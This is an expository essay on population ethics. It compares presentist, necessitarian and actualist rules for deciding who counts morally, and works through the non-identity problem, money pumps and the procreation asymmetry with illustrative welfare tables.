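# Fixing in Advance Who Counts Morally, or Letting the Set Change: The Population-Ethics Arguments

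## Which beings count, and how the answer can be manipulated

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people (or other beings) will ever exist, who they will be, and how well their lives will go. It bears on having children, climate policy and the risk of human extinction. According to many moral theories, people should promote everyone's welfare. Who "everyone" includes is fairly clear when the same individuals will exist whatever anyone does, but it needs much more explanation when a choice affects who will exist.

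Suppose four adults farm a valley and share 120 sacks of grain a year equally among everyone who counts, so each receives 30. One of them, Ada, has two children. If the children count from birth, every share drops to 20. Ada's household now receives 60 sacks instead of 30, and the other three farmers each lose a third of their grain because of a decision they had no part in. With eight children, her household would receive 90 of the 120 sacks. The farmers could prevent this by permanently limiting who counts to the original four. But if Ada then died, her neighbours could let her children starve without breaking any rule, even if they had plenty of grain.

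### Kinds and individuals

A moral patient is a being whose welfare or interests count morally for its own sake. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, distinguishes this from moral agency. A baby cannot judge right from wrong, but those who can should still care how it fares. The work also divides the problem of who counts into two questions: which entities can have well-being, and whose well-being matters. The first question is about kinds of being, and the disputed cases include fish, embryos and non-biological minds. The second becomes a question about individuals when a choice affects who exists. Everyone in the valley may agree that human children can have well-being and still disagree about whether the welfare of a child not yet conceived gives Ada any reason to have that child.

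Rules for deciding which beings count can take several forms. A *rigid list* names certain individuals at one date and never changes, even when new beings come to exist. An *updating set* changes with each choice, so newcomers count once they exist. A *fixed criterion* is an unchanging test, such as the capacity to suffer, that any number of new individuals may pass.

A fixed criterion does not by itself prevent manipulation, even though nobody can tamper with the criterion. Ada's children can suffer, so they meet it, and the shares fall exactly as before. The criterion also leaves open whether a child's welfare counts before anyone decides to conceive it, only after birth, or only if it will in fact be born. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson made the underlying logical point in a passage included in the anthology *Intergenerational Justice*. "For all persons x, x should be as happy as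 possible" is equivalent to the claim that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. This conditional does not specify how many persons there should be, and a world with nobody in it satisfies it. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) also insisted that unborn people are not a special kind of people. On that view, there are no possible children to whom the criterion could apply.

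### Welfare levels and Narveson's slogan

Comparing outcomes with different people in them takes some notation. A welfare level is a number for how well a whole life goes, and a life above zero is worth living. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, sets zero at a life without experiences of any sort, one lived in a coma throughout. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, allow a neutral life to contain good and bad in equal measure as well. For a person who does not exist in an outcome, Broome writes Ω, which marks an absence and is not a very low level of welfare. The difference shows up in the arithmetic:

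| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 4 | Ω | 8 | 4 |
| y | 4 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 5 |
| z | 6 | 4 | Ω | 10 | 5 |

Replacing Ω with 0 in the first row would leave the total at 8 but lower the average from 4 to about 2.7.

Totals and averages can also rank outcomes differently. In an example from Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 100 people at level 10 and 200 people at level 5 both make a total of 1,000, but the second population's average is half the first's. Neither figure shows whether particular people are better or worse off. Broome points out that an average can be raised either by making existing people better off or by creating people who are better off than those who already exist. Outcomes y and z have the same average, but only z benefits anyone who already existed.

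Many people care only about the first way. Narveson's slogan is "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people," which Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* traces to a 1973 paper. Broome (2005) shares the thought and calls it the intuition of neutrality. His earlier article gives some evidence of how deeply people hold it. Most people think a couple who would neither gain nor lose by having a child do nothing wrong if they decide against it for a trivial reason, even if the child would almost certainly have had a good life. Economists who put a value on saving a young person's life almost never include the welfare of that person's future descendants.

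Broome also reports two arguments from Narveson. The first is that one outcome is better than another only if it is better *for* someone, and existing cannot be better for a person than not existing, because if the person never existed there would be nobody to be worse off. The second is that if people owe the duty to promote welfare to those whose welfare is at stake, they cannot owe it to someone who will never exist, because they would fail nobody by neglecting it.

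The intuition has a limit, since most people think it wrong to have a child whose life would be short and contain nothing but pain. Together the two judgements make up the procreation asymmetry. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell and Kaczmarek, 2026) states it in terms of permission, so that, other things equal, it is impermissible to create a miserable person and permissible not to create a happy one. Others state it in terms of good and bad outcomes.

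Either way it is hard to reconcile with Narveson's first argument. If existence cannot be better for the happy child, it presumably cannot be worse for the miserable one. A defender can reply that a life of suffering is bad for the person who lives it, even if it is not worse for them than never existing. But then, as Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill observe, a happy life would seem to be good for the person who lives it in the same way, which would remove the reason for neutrality. Views that keep neutrality are *person-affecting*. On these views, extra people's welfare does not count in the way other people's does, so nobody has to create happy people, other things equal. *Impersonal* views rank outcomes by the welfare in them, whoever has it.

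### Choosing over time

If newcomers count once they exist, the same rule can give one answer before a birth and another after it. What a person ends up with then depends on how far ahead that person looks. Michael St Jules put forward a convenient case in the discussion beneath Rohin Shah's post *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* (2022). Someone would enjoy having a child, but not the work of being a good parent. St Jules gave only the ordering of the outcomes, and these numbers fit it:

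```
Now: have a child?
 |-- No ............................. parent 5, child Ω
 |-- Yes --> Later: how much effort?
              |-- Little ............ parent 6, child 3
              |-- Much .............. parent 4, child 8
```

If the parent uses an updating set, they choose by the total welfare of whoever exists at the moment of choice. Before the child exists, only the parent counts, and a welfare of 6 for the parent looks attractive. Once the child exists, the child's welfare counts too, so much effort (a total of 12) beats little effort (a total of 9).

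A parent who chooses step by step, without foresight, has the child hoping for 6, then finds that the rule now requires much effort and ends up with 4, less than the 5 available without a child. A parent who uses backward induction starts from the last choice. The rule will require much effort once the child exists, so the real options today are 4 with a child and 5 without, and the parent has no child. A parent who holds to a plan decides at the outset to have a child and make little effort, and does so.

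The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* labels these ways of choosing naive, sophisticated and resolute, and illustrates them with Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and still get home. A naive Ulysses sails past unrestrained, trusting that he will keep going, while a sophisticated one predicts that he will stop and has the crew tie him to the mast. The entry gives reason to doubt that resolute choice makes sense, since it seems to require people to act against what they prefer, all things considered, at the time. The encyclopedia's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how the philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have defended versions of resolute choice on the ground that rational agents sometimes do better by keeping to plans they had good reason to adopt.

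In population cases, the resolute option has a further drawback that Ulysses did not face, since his plan binds only himself. The resolute parent leaves a child at welfare level 3 who could have had 8, even though the child now counts under the parent's own rule.

Ben Millwood objected to backward induction in the discussion of Shah's post, finding it unreasonable for an ethical system to make people deliberately frustrate their own later choices. St Jules saw little wrong with this, because a would-be parent who stays childless to avoid an obligation leaves nobody else worse off. Whether this reply is convincing depends largely on whether one already accepts neutrality.

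### Forms of manipulation

Three kinds of problems recur when people apply rules about who counts. The literature has no agreed list of these problems, and the names below are working labels for testing the rules.

*Loss by steps* occurs when a rule permits each step in a sequence, yet the sequence ends worse for those the rule is meant to serve. Shah gives an example with three worlds: one without Alice, one in which Alice has a moderately good life, and one in which she is very happy. Someone who applies Narveson's slogan one trade at a time will accept a cent to move from the first world to the second, because they are neutral about making happy people. They will then pay a dollar to move to the third, because they favour making people happy, and accept a cent to move back to the first. They end up where they started, 98 cents poorer. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. This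 one works because neutrality ranks the world without Alice level with both of the others, although the third is plainly better than the second.

Thornley replied in the discussion that each main family of person-affecting theories avoids the pump by rejecting one of the trades, and Shah agreed that the target was the untutored intuition. This kind of loss can also happen without anyone exploiting the person. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, which *Dynamic Choice* retells, a man earns $10,000 each time he turns an electric current up by an imperceptible notch, and he can never permanently turn it back down. Each notch is worth it to him, but after a thousand of them he has ten million dollars, is in excruciating pain, and would rather have stayed at zero.

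*Gain by adding claimants* is getting a verdict or a larger share just by creating beings that count. Ada's move from 30 sacks to 60 is a clear example, at least if she controls what her children receive. An official whose task is to raise average welfare could succeed by moving from outcome x to outcome y in the table above, without helping Ann or Ben.

*Gain by adding options* occurs when a forbidden act becomes permitted because someone adds an option that nobody takes. Campbell and Kaczmarek discuss a case of Jacob Ross's under the rule "minimise total harm". A person's harm here is the gap between the welfare they get and the most they could have had, and people who never exist suffer no harm.

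| Option | Anne | Bob | Harm, options 1 and 2 only | Harm, all three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ω | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 990 |
| 3 | −2000 | 1000 | – | 2010 |

When only two options are available, leaving Anne at 1 is wrong. Adding a third option, which is atrocious for Anne and which the rule itself forbids, makes leaving her at 1 required, because Bob could now complain that he might have had 1,000. Anyone who wants to keep Anne at 1 therefore only needs to make option 3 available.

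### How much exploitability counts

The case against an exploitable rule is strongest when following the rule defeats its own purpose. If a rule is meant to serve certain people, and following it faithfully leaves them with less than they could have had, its defenders cannot reply that this is a loss only by someone else's standard. Similarly, the usual objection to a sure loss in decision theory is that the agent ends up with something worse by the agent's own standards.

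The complaint about added options is instead that the verdict seems to depend on something morally irrelevant. Thornley illustrates this with an old story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie rather than blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and says he will have the blueberry in that case. In the moral version, a waiter can make it wrong to order the apple by adding a dish that it would also be wrong to order.

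These arguments are not decisive. Arguments from sequences rely on assumptions about how people choose, and an agent with foresight escapes the simplest pumps, although *Dynamic Choice* notes variants that catch agents who correctly anticipate every offer. It is also normal for whether an act is wrong to depend in some ways on the other options. In one of Broome's examples, a couple can have no child, a child at level 2, or the same child at level 1. Having the child at level 1 is wrong if they could have given the child level 2, but acceptable, on the neutrality intuition, if they could not. Ross's case is suspicious because nobody should take the added option, yet adding it excuses an act that was wrong without it.

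A deeper reason for caution in cases with added claimants is that a true principle may also be exploitable. A duty to rescue gives kidnappers leverage, but few people conclude that there is no such duty. Even if Ada had her two children in order to collect their grain, the children are just as hungry. The neighbours could give the grain directly to the children, or deduct that grain from Ada's own share, before considering whether to exclude the children from the count.

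## Counting only people who exist already or will exist whatever we do

The simplest way to stop Ada's future children from changing the shares is to leave them out until their existence is settled. Philosophers disagree about what settles it. *Presentists* count only people who exist at the time of a choice. *Necessitarians* count only people who will exist whichever option someone chooses, and these may include people not yet born. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, describes person-affecting views generally as making the importance of a person's welfare depend on "temporal or modal status". The relevant status is temporal for presentists (whether the person exists yet) and modal for necessitarians (whether the person's existence depends on the choice).

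Peter Singer's "prior existence" view is a utilitarian version of necessitarianism. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, defines it as maximising the utility of only those beings who already exist or will exist whatever is decided. Heyd (1992), in *Genethics*, draws a similar line, but where it falls depends on who is choosing. People are "potential" for anyone whose choice decides whether they will exist, and "actual" for everyone else. Potential people have no moral status at all for the chooser, so decisions about creating people should depend only on the interests, ideals, rights and duties of the creators and other actual people. Heyd calls this view generocentrism.

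Suppose a town council must choose between two building plans, P and Q. Ann is alive. Ben's parents intend to have him next year under either plan. Cal will exist only under P, and Dee only under Q. For simplicity, suppose each view adds up the welfare of the people it counts.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | P against Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare under P | 6 | 5 | 9 | Ω | |
| Welfare under Q | 5 | 7 | Ω | 4 | |
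| Presentism | counts | – | – | – | 6 to 5 |
| Necessitarianism, prior existence | counts | counts | – | – | 11 to 12 |
| Heyd, with the council choosing | counts | counts | – | – | 11 to 12 |
| Heyd, with Ben's parents choosing | counts | – | – | – | 6 to 5 |
| Everyone's welfare | counts | counts | counts | counts | 20 to 16 |

The last two versions of Heyd's view differ because Ben's parents could still decide against having him, while the council has no say. Heyd accepts such results and gives the example of two couples on a desert island who cannot interfere in each other's plans. Each couple must consider the other couple's future child, but not its own. A person can also go from actual to potential when somebody learns how to prevent the conception, or gains the power and the right to do so. An awkward consequence is that a government that may legitimately control births has fewer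 future people to consider than one that must leave the decision to parents.

Necessitarianism is itself ambiguous, as the British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in an early reply to Narveson and Singer. In a case from Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, a woman plans to conceive in a few months, and her child will have a disability unless she has treatment now. The treatment will not change which child she has. Some illustrative numbers:

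| Option | Woman | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 8 | 9 |
| No treatment | 9 | 5 |
| Stay childless | 6 | Ω |

If we compare the options two at a time and count everyone who exists in both, treatment beats no treatment by 17 to 14. If we count only those who exist under *every* option, the child doesn't count, because the woman could stay childless, and going without treatment is best. If we remove the childless option, which she has no wish to use, the child counts again and treatment is best. The woman can therefore gain by adding an option she doesn't want, and Parfit thought this might be reason enough to reject the stricter reading.

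### A medicine now or next year

Presentism has a different weakness, which is that its verdict can change when a decision is delayed. Suppose a clinic has one course of a medicine. It could give existing patients a total of 10 units of welfare, or give 30 units to a child with a serious illness who is certain to be born next year. Today a presentist clinic compares 10 with 0 and favours the patients. Once the child is born, it compares 10 with 30 and favours the child. The illness and the medicine have not changed, but presentism updates the set of people who count, and the child is now in it.

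Updating can cause losses. Suppose the medicine will arrive only after the birth, but the clinic can promise it to the patients today. If the clinic later cancelled the promise, the patients would lose 2 units. The clinic can make the promise irrevocable at a loss of 1 unit.

| What the clinic does | Patients | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no promise, then treats the child | 0 | 30 |
| Promises the medicine to the patients, then cancels | −2 | 30 |
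| Promises it irrevocably | 9 | 0 |

A clinic that chooses step by step makes the promise today, because 10 is more than 0, and cancels it next year, because 28 is more than 10. The result is a loss by steps, in which the patients end up worse off than if the clinic had done nothing today and the child is no better off. A clinic with foresight makes the irrevocable promise instead. It gives up some of its patients' welfare to prevent its own staff from helping a sick child, even though the staff would be following the same rule.

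Necessitarianism avoids this problem because the child will exist whatever we do, so 30 is better than 10 at both dates. But in other cases the set of people who count still changes. In the example of the parent deciding how much effort to make, the child counts only after the parent has chosen to have it.

A rigid list drawn up today would also prevent the clinic from changing its mind, but only by excluding the child permanently, whereas presentism at least counts the child once it is born. Under the list, ten units for the listed patients would outweigh 30 for the child even twenty years from now, and a single unit for them would outweigh a thousand for the child.

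### Narveson's two arguments

The usual case for leaving some people out starts with two arguments that Broome attributes to Narveson. The argument about outcomes has two premises, that an outcome is better only if it is better *for* someone and that existing is never better for a person than not existing.

Narveson supports the claim about existence by asking whether a child is happier as a result of being born. "Happier" compares two states, and there is no earlier state of the child. Narveson also imagines a king telling the people of Fervia that their happiness is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will join the country. Average happiness goes up, but no Fervian who heard the announcement gains anything.

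One can argue that existing is sometimes better for a person than never existing. Singer, for example, describes future people in a damaged world as better off existing than not existing, provided their lives are worth living. Parfit accepts Narveson's contrary claim for the sake of argument but warns that much depends on it. If creating happy people benefits them, a principle of benefiting people may recommend creating as many as the total view does, and its person-affecting wording no longer supports neutrality.

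Heyd's book gives a deeper defence of the claim that outcomes must be better for someone. Heyd argues that nothing has value except in relation to beings with wants, needs or interests, and compares people to the metre bar in Paris, which sets the measure for other things but cannot itself be measured. On this account it makes no sense to ask whether a populated world is better than an empty one. Heyd admits that there is no direct refutation of the impersonal alternative and that the two approaches have to be judged against each other on their overall results. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart could not help preferring a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, which Narveson regarded as a matter of taste.

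Taste seems a weaker explanation when the number of people stays the same but their quality of life differs. Suppose a couple will have one child, either a daughter who would have a wonderful life or a son whose life would be barely worth living. If the choice affects nobody else, it follows from Narveson's two premises that having the daughter would be no better.

The other argument is that every duty exists for the sake of some person, so nobody fails in a duty to a person who never exists. Narveson compares this to promising. People ought to keep the promises they make, but they do not have to make as many promises as possible. Likewise, people have duties to their children but no duty to have more children. The most doubtful step is the claim that every duty must concern an identifiable person, since it may seem that we ought to avoid ruining the planet even if we cannot identify anyone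 who would be worse off.

Narveson also thinks it is wrong to have a child who will be miserable, and explains the difference as follows. A duty to relieve suffering applies to everyone who suffers, so it can be breached only if such a person exists. Having the miserable child makes a breach possible, while having no child does not. But Narveson sees that if there were also a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, the same reasoning would count against having almost any child, because almost any child will fall short of that. Narveson therefore doubts that there is such a duty. The asymmetry then depends on there being a duty to prevent misery and no equally strong duty to maximise happiness, which does not follow merely from the fact that neither duty can be breached towards someone who never exists.

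Presentism and necessitarianism do worse with the miserable child. Suppose having a child with a welfare of −50 would raise a parent's welfare from 5 to 6. The child does not exist yet and need not exist, so neither view counts the −50, and both favour having the child. Narveson's reasoning about duties takes account of what will happen to the child if it is born, so it does not support a rule that ignores the child until after the decision. Heyd, who denies potential people any moral status, holds that a consistent view has consequences Narveson was unwilling to accept. A parent's own ideals, or the distress of other actual people, could still count against having the child.

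*The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes the circle that would follow if a child counted as soon as the parent decided to have it. A merely possible child does not count, so the parent may decide to have it. That decision makes it a future child whose misery counts, so the parent must decide against having it. The child is then merely possible again, and the parent may again decide to have it. Heyd avoids the circle by treating the child as merely potential for its parents until they have created it, since they can change their minds before then. The child's misery therefore never counts in its own right when they decide whether to have it.

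### When the choice determines who exists

Most future children will not be miserable, but they raise a different problem for this view. Singer retells two cases from Parfit. One woman is three months pregnant, and her child will have a disability unless she takes a pill with no side effects. Another woman has not conceived yet. Any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same disability, but a child she conceives later will not. Even with the disability, either woman's child would have a life worth living. Suppose a child's welfare would be 40 with the disability and 70 without it.

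If the pregnant woman refuses the pill, her child has 40 and could have had 70. If the other woman does not wait, her child also has 40 but could never have had 70, because waiting would have produced someone else. Most people think both women would be acting wrongly, and Singer thinks they would be equally wrong if the pill and the wait were equally easy. The second case is an example of the *non-identity problem*, in which an act seems wrong because later people fare badly, even though none of them fares worse than they otherwise would have.

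The problem relies on a fact about conception: if your parents had not conceived you around the time they did, you would never have existed. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, calls this the Time-Dependence Claim. Some philosophers say instead that a child from different cells would still have been you if it were similar enough to you. Parfit replies that this makes no practical difference, because a child conceived two months later would be about as different from you as an ordinary sibling.

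The same thing happens on a much larger scale with public policy. In Parfit's Depletion case, people use up resources and leave their successors worse off. Singer adapts it to climate change, and Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, has a similar case. Cutting emissions would make the 8 billion people alive now slightly worse off and give trillions of later people much better lives. It would also change who meets whom and when they have children, so that after two centuries the two policies would have no people in common. With illustrative welfare levels, and ignoring the generations in between, the choice looks like this:

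| Policy | 8 billion alive now | 1 trillion later people | 1 trillion different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 61 | 40 | Ω |
| Cut emissions | 60 | Ω | 70 |

Presentism and necessitarianism both favour business as usual, by one unit for each person alive. They would still favour it if the 40 fell to 1 or to −40, because the people in that column do not count when the choice is made. Parfit says that it might be defensible to give the further future less weight, but that this approach gives it none. Singer concludes that the prior existence view leaves out "something vital".

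The difficulty comes from choices that affect who will exist, not from distance in time. *The Further Future* begins with someone who leaves a man-trap on their land, which maims a five-year-old child ten years later. Nobody would excuse this because the child did not exist when the trap was set. Presentism has trouble even with this case, while necessitarianism gives the right answer as long as the child would have existed anyway. But necessitarianism fails in the next case, Risky Policy, where a community chooses an energy policy that raises the standard of living for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. If the community had chosen the safe policy, those victims would never have been born.

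Singer once tried to repair the prior existence view by counting a fixed number of people instead of particular individuals. If at least 100 people will exist whatever we do, we compare the best-off 100 under each policy, whoever they turn out to be. This handles the woman who could wait, since one child will exist either way and 70 is more than 40. Parfit objected that the number changes as the population grows. Here is a version of the objection with numbers, starting from a generation of 100 people and assuming that the population cannot shrink:

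| Population | Better-off half | Worse-off half | Average of best-off 100 | Average of best-off 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 at 10 | 50 at 10 | 10 | – |
| B | 100 at 12 | 100 at 4 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 200 at 9 | 200 at 3 | 9 | 9 |

The first generation compares the best-off 100 and chooses B for its successors. But once there are 200 people, the next generation has to compare the best-off 200, and it chooses C. C is worse than A by the standard the first generation used. The process can continue, with the population growing and the average falling each time. Keeping the number at 100 forever would stop it, but then most people alive would be what Parfit calls "second-class citizens", with their welfare wholly subordinate to an elite's. Singer rejected that option, and eventually gave up the prior existence view because of Parfit's criticism.

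Giving even a small weight to the people left out would change the conclusion about climate. *The Point of View of the Universe* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2014) suggests that someone who finds the prior existence view more plausible should still allow for being mistaken, and might give a possible future life 10 per cent of the value of a similar existing one. In the emissions table, a tenth of the difference between 40 and 70 is 3 units. For a trillion people, that adds up to 3 trillion units, far more than the 8 billion that the present generation would lose.

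Pummer's solution stays closer to the person-affecting idea. Someone with 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering has a life worth living, but the suffering is still a reason, from that person's own point of view, not to create them. So if later people would suffer less under the emissions policy, there is a reason to adopt it. Happiness gives a reason that can *permit* creating someone but never require it, which keeps the view from forbidding nearly all births. Singer discusses an older view that lacks this protection and treats each unsatisfied preference as a debit that satisfaction merely cancels. Since every real life leaves some preferences unsatisfied, that view implies it would have been better if none of us had been born.

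Pummer's approach seems right about climate policies that would cause droughts and disease. It is less helpful if the two sets of future people would suffer equally but one set would have much more joy, because many people would still think we ought to choose the happier future.

### Amy and Bobby

Thornley counts Heyd, David Boonin and Joe Horton among a growing number of philosophers who deny that anyone does wrong in non-identity cases. In the simplest case, which Thornley calls One-Shot Non-Identity, someone must create either Amy at welfare level 1 or Bobby at level 100. *Narrow* person-affecting views permit either choice, while *wide* views require creating Bobby.

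People who accept the narrow verdict can explain it the same way they explain their neutrality about making happy people. Amy has a life worth living and could not have had a better one, and Bobby, who will never exist, cannot object. Heyd thinks it inconsistent to tie all value to effects on particular people and then prefer one world to another because different people would be happier in it. But arguments for the narrow verdict can justify too much. Risberg shows in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* that Boonin's argument also implies that we may create a person whose life is *not* worth living instead of a different person whose life is well worth living.

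Thornley's own objection grants the narrow verdict and adds one option. The result is Expanded Non-Identity:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ω |
| 2 | Ω | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

If option 1 is still permissible, we may leave Amy at 1 when she could have had 10 in a perfectly equal world where the only other person also has a good life. If option 3 is permissible, we may reduce Bobby from 100 to 10 to create Amy with a mediocre life. Even total utilitarianism forbids that, since total welfare would fall from 100 to 20. If only option 2 is permissible, then adding option 3, which is wrong to choose, has made option 1 wrong to choose, as in Morgenbesser's pie order.

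Each of the two readings of necessitarianism has a different problem here. If only people who exist under all three options count, then neither Amy nor Bobby counts, and every option is permissible, including the two that look wrong. If we instead compare options in pairs, option 3 is better than option 1 for Amy, and option 2 is better than option 3 for Bobby. Only option 2 is then permissible, although it was no better than option 1 when those were the only two choices. Presentism permits all three options because neither Amy nor Bobby exists yet.

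A defender of narrow views might try to accept one of these results. They might say that option 1 stays permissible because option 3 harms Bobby, who could have had 100. Thornley answers that this is a reason to prefer option 2 to option 3, but not a reason to prefer option 1, which does nothing for Bobby because he does not exist in it. Accepting that only option 2 is permissible looks more promising. Morgenbesser has no apparent reason to switch pies, but a defender can say that option 3 gives Amy a complaint, since she could have had 10. Thornley then asks for whose sake we must switch to option 2. It cannot be for Amy's, since she has a good life in option 1 and no life in option 2. If it is for Bobby's, we would have had to create him in the original case too. A defender may reply that what matters is avoiding complaints, and that nobody needs to benefit from the switch. This is coherent,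 but it gives up some of the original appeal of caring about what is good for particular people.

Wide views avoid these problems by requiring us to create Bobby rather than Amy in the one-shot case. They run into difficulty when there are two decisions. In Two-Shot Non-Identity, someone first chooses whether to create Amy at 1 and later, when that choice can't be changed, whether to create Bobby at 100. Wide views are still person-affecting, so they treat each choice on its own as optional. But someone who creates Amy and then declines to create Bobby has produced the same outcome that wide views prohibit in the one-shot case.

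Suppose the view permits this sequence. Thornley imagines a left lever that creates Amy and a right lever that prevents Bobby's creation. Pulling both is permissible if the levers move separately, but wrong if they are tied together so that the only options are to pull both or neither. If the view instead forbids the sequence, a parent who had a child with a modest life decades ago must now have a happier child. With the order reversed, a parent who once declined to have a very happy child may not now have a slightly less happy one, even if that child's life would be wonderful.

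One reply, which Thornley credits to Olle Risberg, is that tying the levers together matters because it removes the options of creating both people or neither. Thornley responds with a case that has four buttons, for Amy alone, Bobby alone, both and neither. Risberg's reply would permit pressing the button for Amy alone, which supporters of wide views would hardly want. A better reply is to rule out any plan that creates Amy alone while it is still possible to create Bobby alone. Once Amy exists, creating Bobby alone is no longer possible, so declining to create him is permissible.

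That reply handles the buttons and both arrangements of the levers. It also resembles the resolute parent's approach, because an early plan rules out something that a later choice will allow. Thornley would again ask for whose sake anyone must plan to create Bobby. The answer could be that people who create others should show some concern for how well those others live, whoever they turn out to be. But this is a concern for future people in general, which neither presentism nor necessitarianism can provide.

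### Serving existing people as a permissible aim

Lukas Gloor, writing for effective altruists, defends person-affecting views as permissible rather than required. Gloor denies that outcomes have a value independent of anyone's interests or goals. When a choice does not affect who exists, people's interests give an altruist fairly clear guidance. When a choice does affect who exists, existing people and possible people may want different things, and possible people would disagree among themselves. One might accept a risk of misery for the chance of a good life, while another would rather never exist. Gloor compares altruism to athletic fitness, which a sprinter and a marathon runner can reasonably pursue in different ways. Similarly, an altruist may aim to benefit those who exist or are sure to exist, or aim to create many happy people.

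Whichever aim altruists adopt, they have minimal duties to anyone they create. They should not create beings that will regret having been born, or beings that will always be miserable, even if those beings are designed to want to exist. They also should not put new beings in poor circumstances if they could easily provide better ones. Gloor compares them to a parent who cares mainly about humanity at large but still may not neglect their own children.

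The duties deal with the miserable child directly, by counting the child's future suffering even before the child exists. This means giving up the claim that possible people have no standing at all, because the suffering they would endure limits what their creators may do, even though they have no right to be created.

Gloor concedes that non-identity cases remain difficult, and suggests treating new people as a group with interests, even if no member of the group would be worse off. Suppose Amy and Bobby did not know which of them would have a life at welfare level 1 and which a life at level 100. They might want both to exist, or neither, or only the happier one, but they would never ask for only the person at level 1. Creating just that person when the alternative is equally easy shows a lack of care. But for a 20-year-old who could have a much happier child by waiting 15 years, the wait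 is a real sacrifice, so Gloor would call it commendable but not obligatory.

This is close to how many people think about having children, but it is harder to apply to climate policy. If each living person would lose one unit by cutting emissions, the duty to provide better circumstances when it is easy probably requires the cuts. If each would lose 15, the duty may lapse, even though a trillion people would then have lives at 40 when a trillion others could have had lives at 70. Because the duty depends on effort, it does not become more demanding as the number of future people grows, yet in Parfit's policy cases the numbers are a large part of what makes the harm seem serious.

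The comparison with parents is also questionable. We let people favour their own children partly because they love them, and partly because almost everyone would be worse off if parents neglected their children. Neither reason obviously applies to favouring strangers alive today over strangers born in two centuries. Gloor can answer that impartiality does not settle how to treat people who might never exist, so favouring existing people needs no special excuse. But only those who agree that there is no fact about which population would be better can give this answer. Anyone who thinks there is such a fact will see Thornley's cases as evidence about it, and will not be satisfied to hear that it is permissible to ignore that fact.

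Gloor's framework changes little for the farmers in the valley. It allows parents to have as many children as they like, provided the children can expect to be happy. Ada could have eight, look after them well and collect her 90 sacks, because once the children exist, they are among the people an altruist is trying to serve.

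## Counting whoever turns out to exist

Presentism and necessitarianism both allow a parent to ignore the misery of a child who would have a welfare of −50, because the child might never exist. Actualists count all and only the people who exist or will exist, including those who exist because of the choice in question.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine took this view, partly because he was generally reluctant to admit that there are merely possible things. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, quotes Quine's proposal to respect the future interests of people now unborn, "but only of future actual people." Quine thought this would support limiting the population and protecting the environment for the people who will live in it.

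Later philosophers have stated the view more exactly. Parsons (2002), in *Axiological actualism*, defends a principle about value, on which the ranking of two states of affairs depends only on how good each is for the people who actually exist. Cohen (2019), in *An Actualist Explanation of the Procreation Asymmetry*, starts from a principle about action, on which an act is permissible if and only if no alternative would be better for actual people.

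Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, counts as actual everyone who has existed, exists or will exist, not only people alive now. Actualists can therefore handle the case of the clinic with one course of medicine better than presentists can. The child who will be born next year already counts, so the clinic compares 10 units for its patients with 30 for the child both before and after the birth.

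Actualism also improves on presentism if business as usual would leave a trillion later people with lives at −40. If that policy were adopted, those people would be actual, and the policy would be wrong because of what it did to them. But suppose their lives would be at 40, and cutting emissions would produce a trillion different people at 70. Actualism then requires whichever policy people in fact adopt. Under business as usual, for example, the people at 40 have good lives that they would otherwise have missed, and the people at 70 never exist and so do not count.

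### The happy child and the miserable child

Actualism's main attraction is that it explains the procreation asymmetry. Suppose a parent's welfare is 5 with or without a child, and the child's would be either 50 or −50. The totals below include only people who exist given what the parent actually does.

| What the parent does | Who counts | Total with the child | Total without | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
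| Has the happy child | parent, child | 55 | 5 | having it was required |
| Does not have the happy child | parent | 5 | 5 | either was permissible |
| Has the miserable child | parent, child | −45 | 5 | having it was wrong |
| Does not have the miserable child | parent | 5 | 5 | either was permissible |

Declining to have the happy child isn't wrong, because no actual person could have been better off, but having the miserable child is wrong, because that child exists and suffers.

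This seems to conflict with Narveson's claim that existing cannot be better or worse for a person than not existing. Spencer's *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* replies that someone who exists can prefer a world in which they were never born, even though they would have had no preferences there. In the same way, never existing could have served an actual person's interests better. Campbell and Kaczmarek's *The Parent Trap* (2025) suggests avoiding the dispute by comparing sums of actual people's welfare, as the table does.

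The last row of the table is a problem because it implies that a parent who refrains from having the miserable child could permissibly have had it. Most people think creating such a child is wrong whether or not anyone does it.

The result is worse if having the child would raise the parent's own welfare from 5 to 6. If the parent has the child, the total for actual people is −44 when it could have been 5, so the parent acts wrongly. If the parent stays childless, only the parent counts, and the parent has a welfare of 5 but could have had 6, so the parent acts wrongly by not having a child who would have suffered terribly.

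### Duties that depend on what one does

Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, raised a similar problem in *Voices From Another World* (2007). Suppose someone must create either Eve or Fay, and either would have a life at −50. If they create Eve, only Eve counts, and she would have been better off never existing, so they ought to have created Fay. If they create Fay, the same reasoning implies that they ought to have created Eve. In a passage that Spencer quotes, Hare describes such an agent as "weakly fated to do what you ought not to do." Gustafsson points out that the option the agent does not take is always right, so this differs from the usual kind of dilemma, in which every option is wrong.

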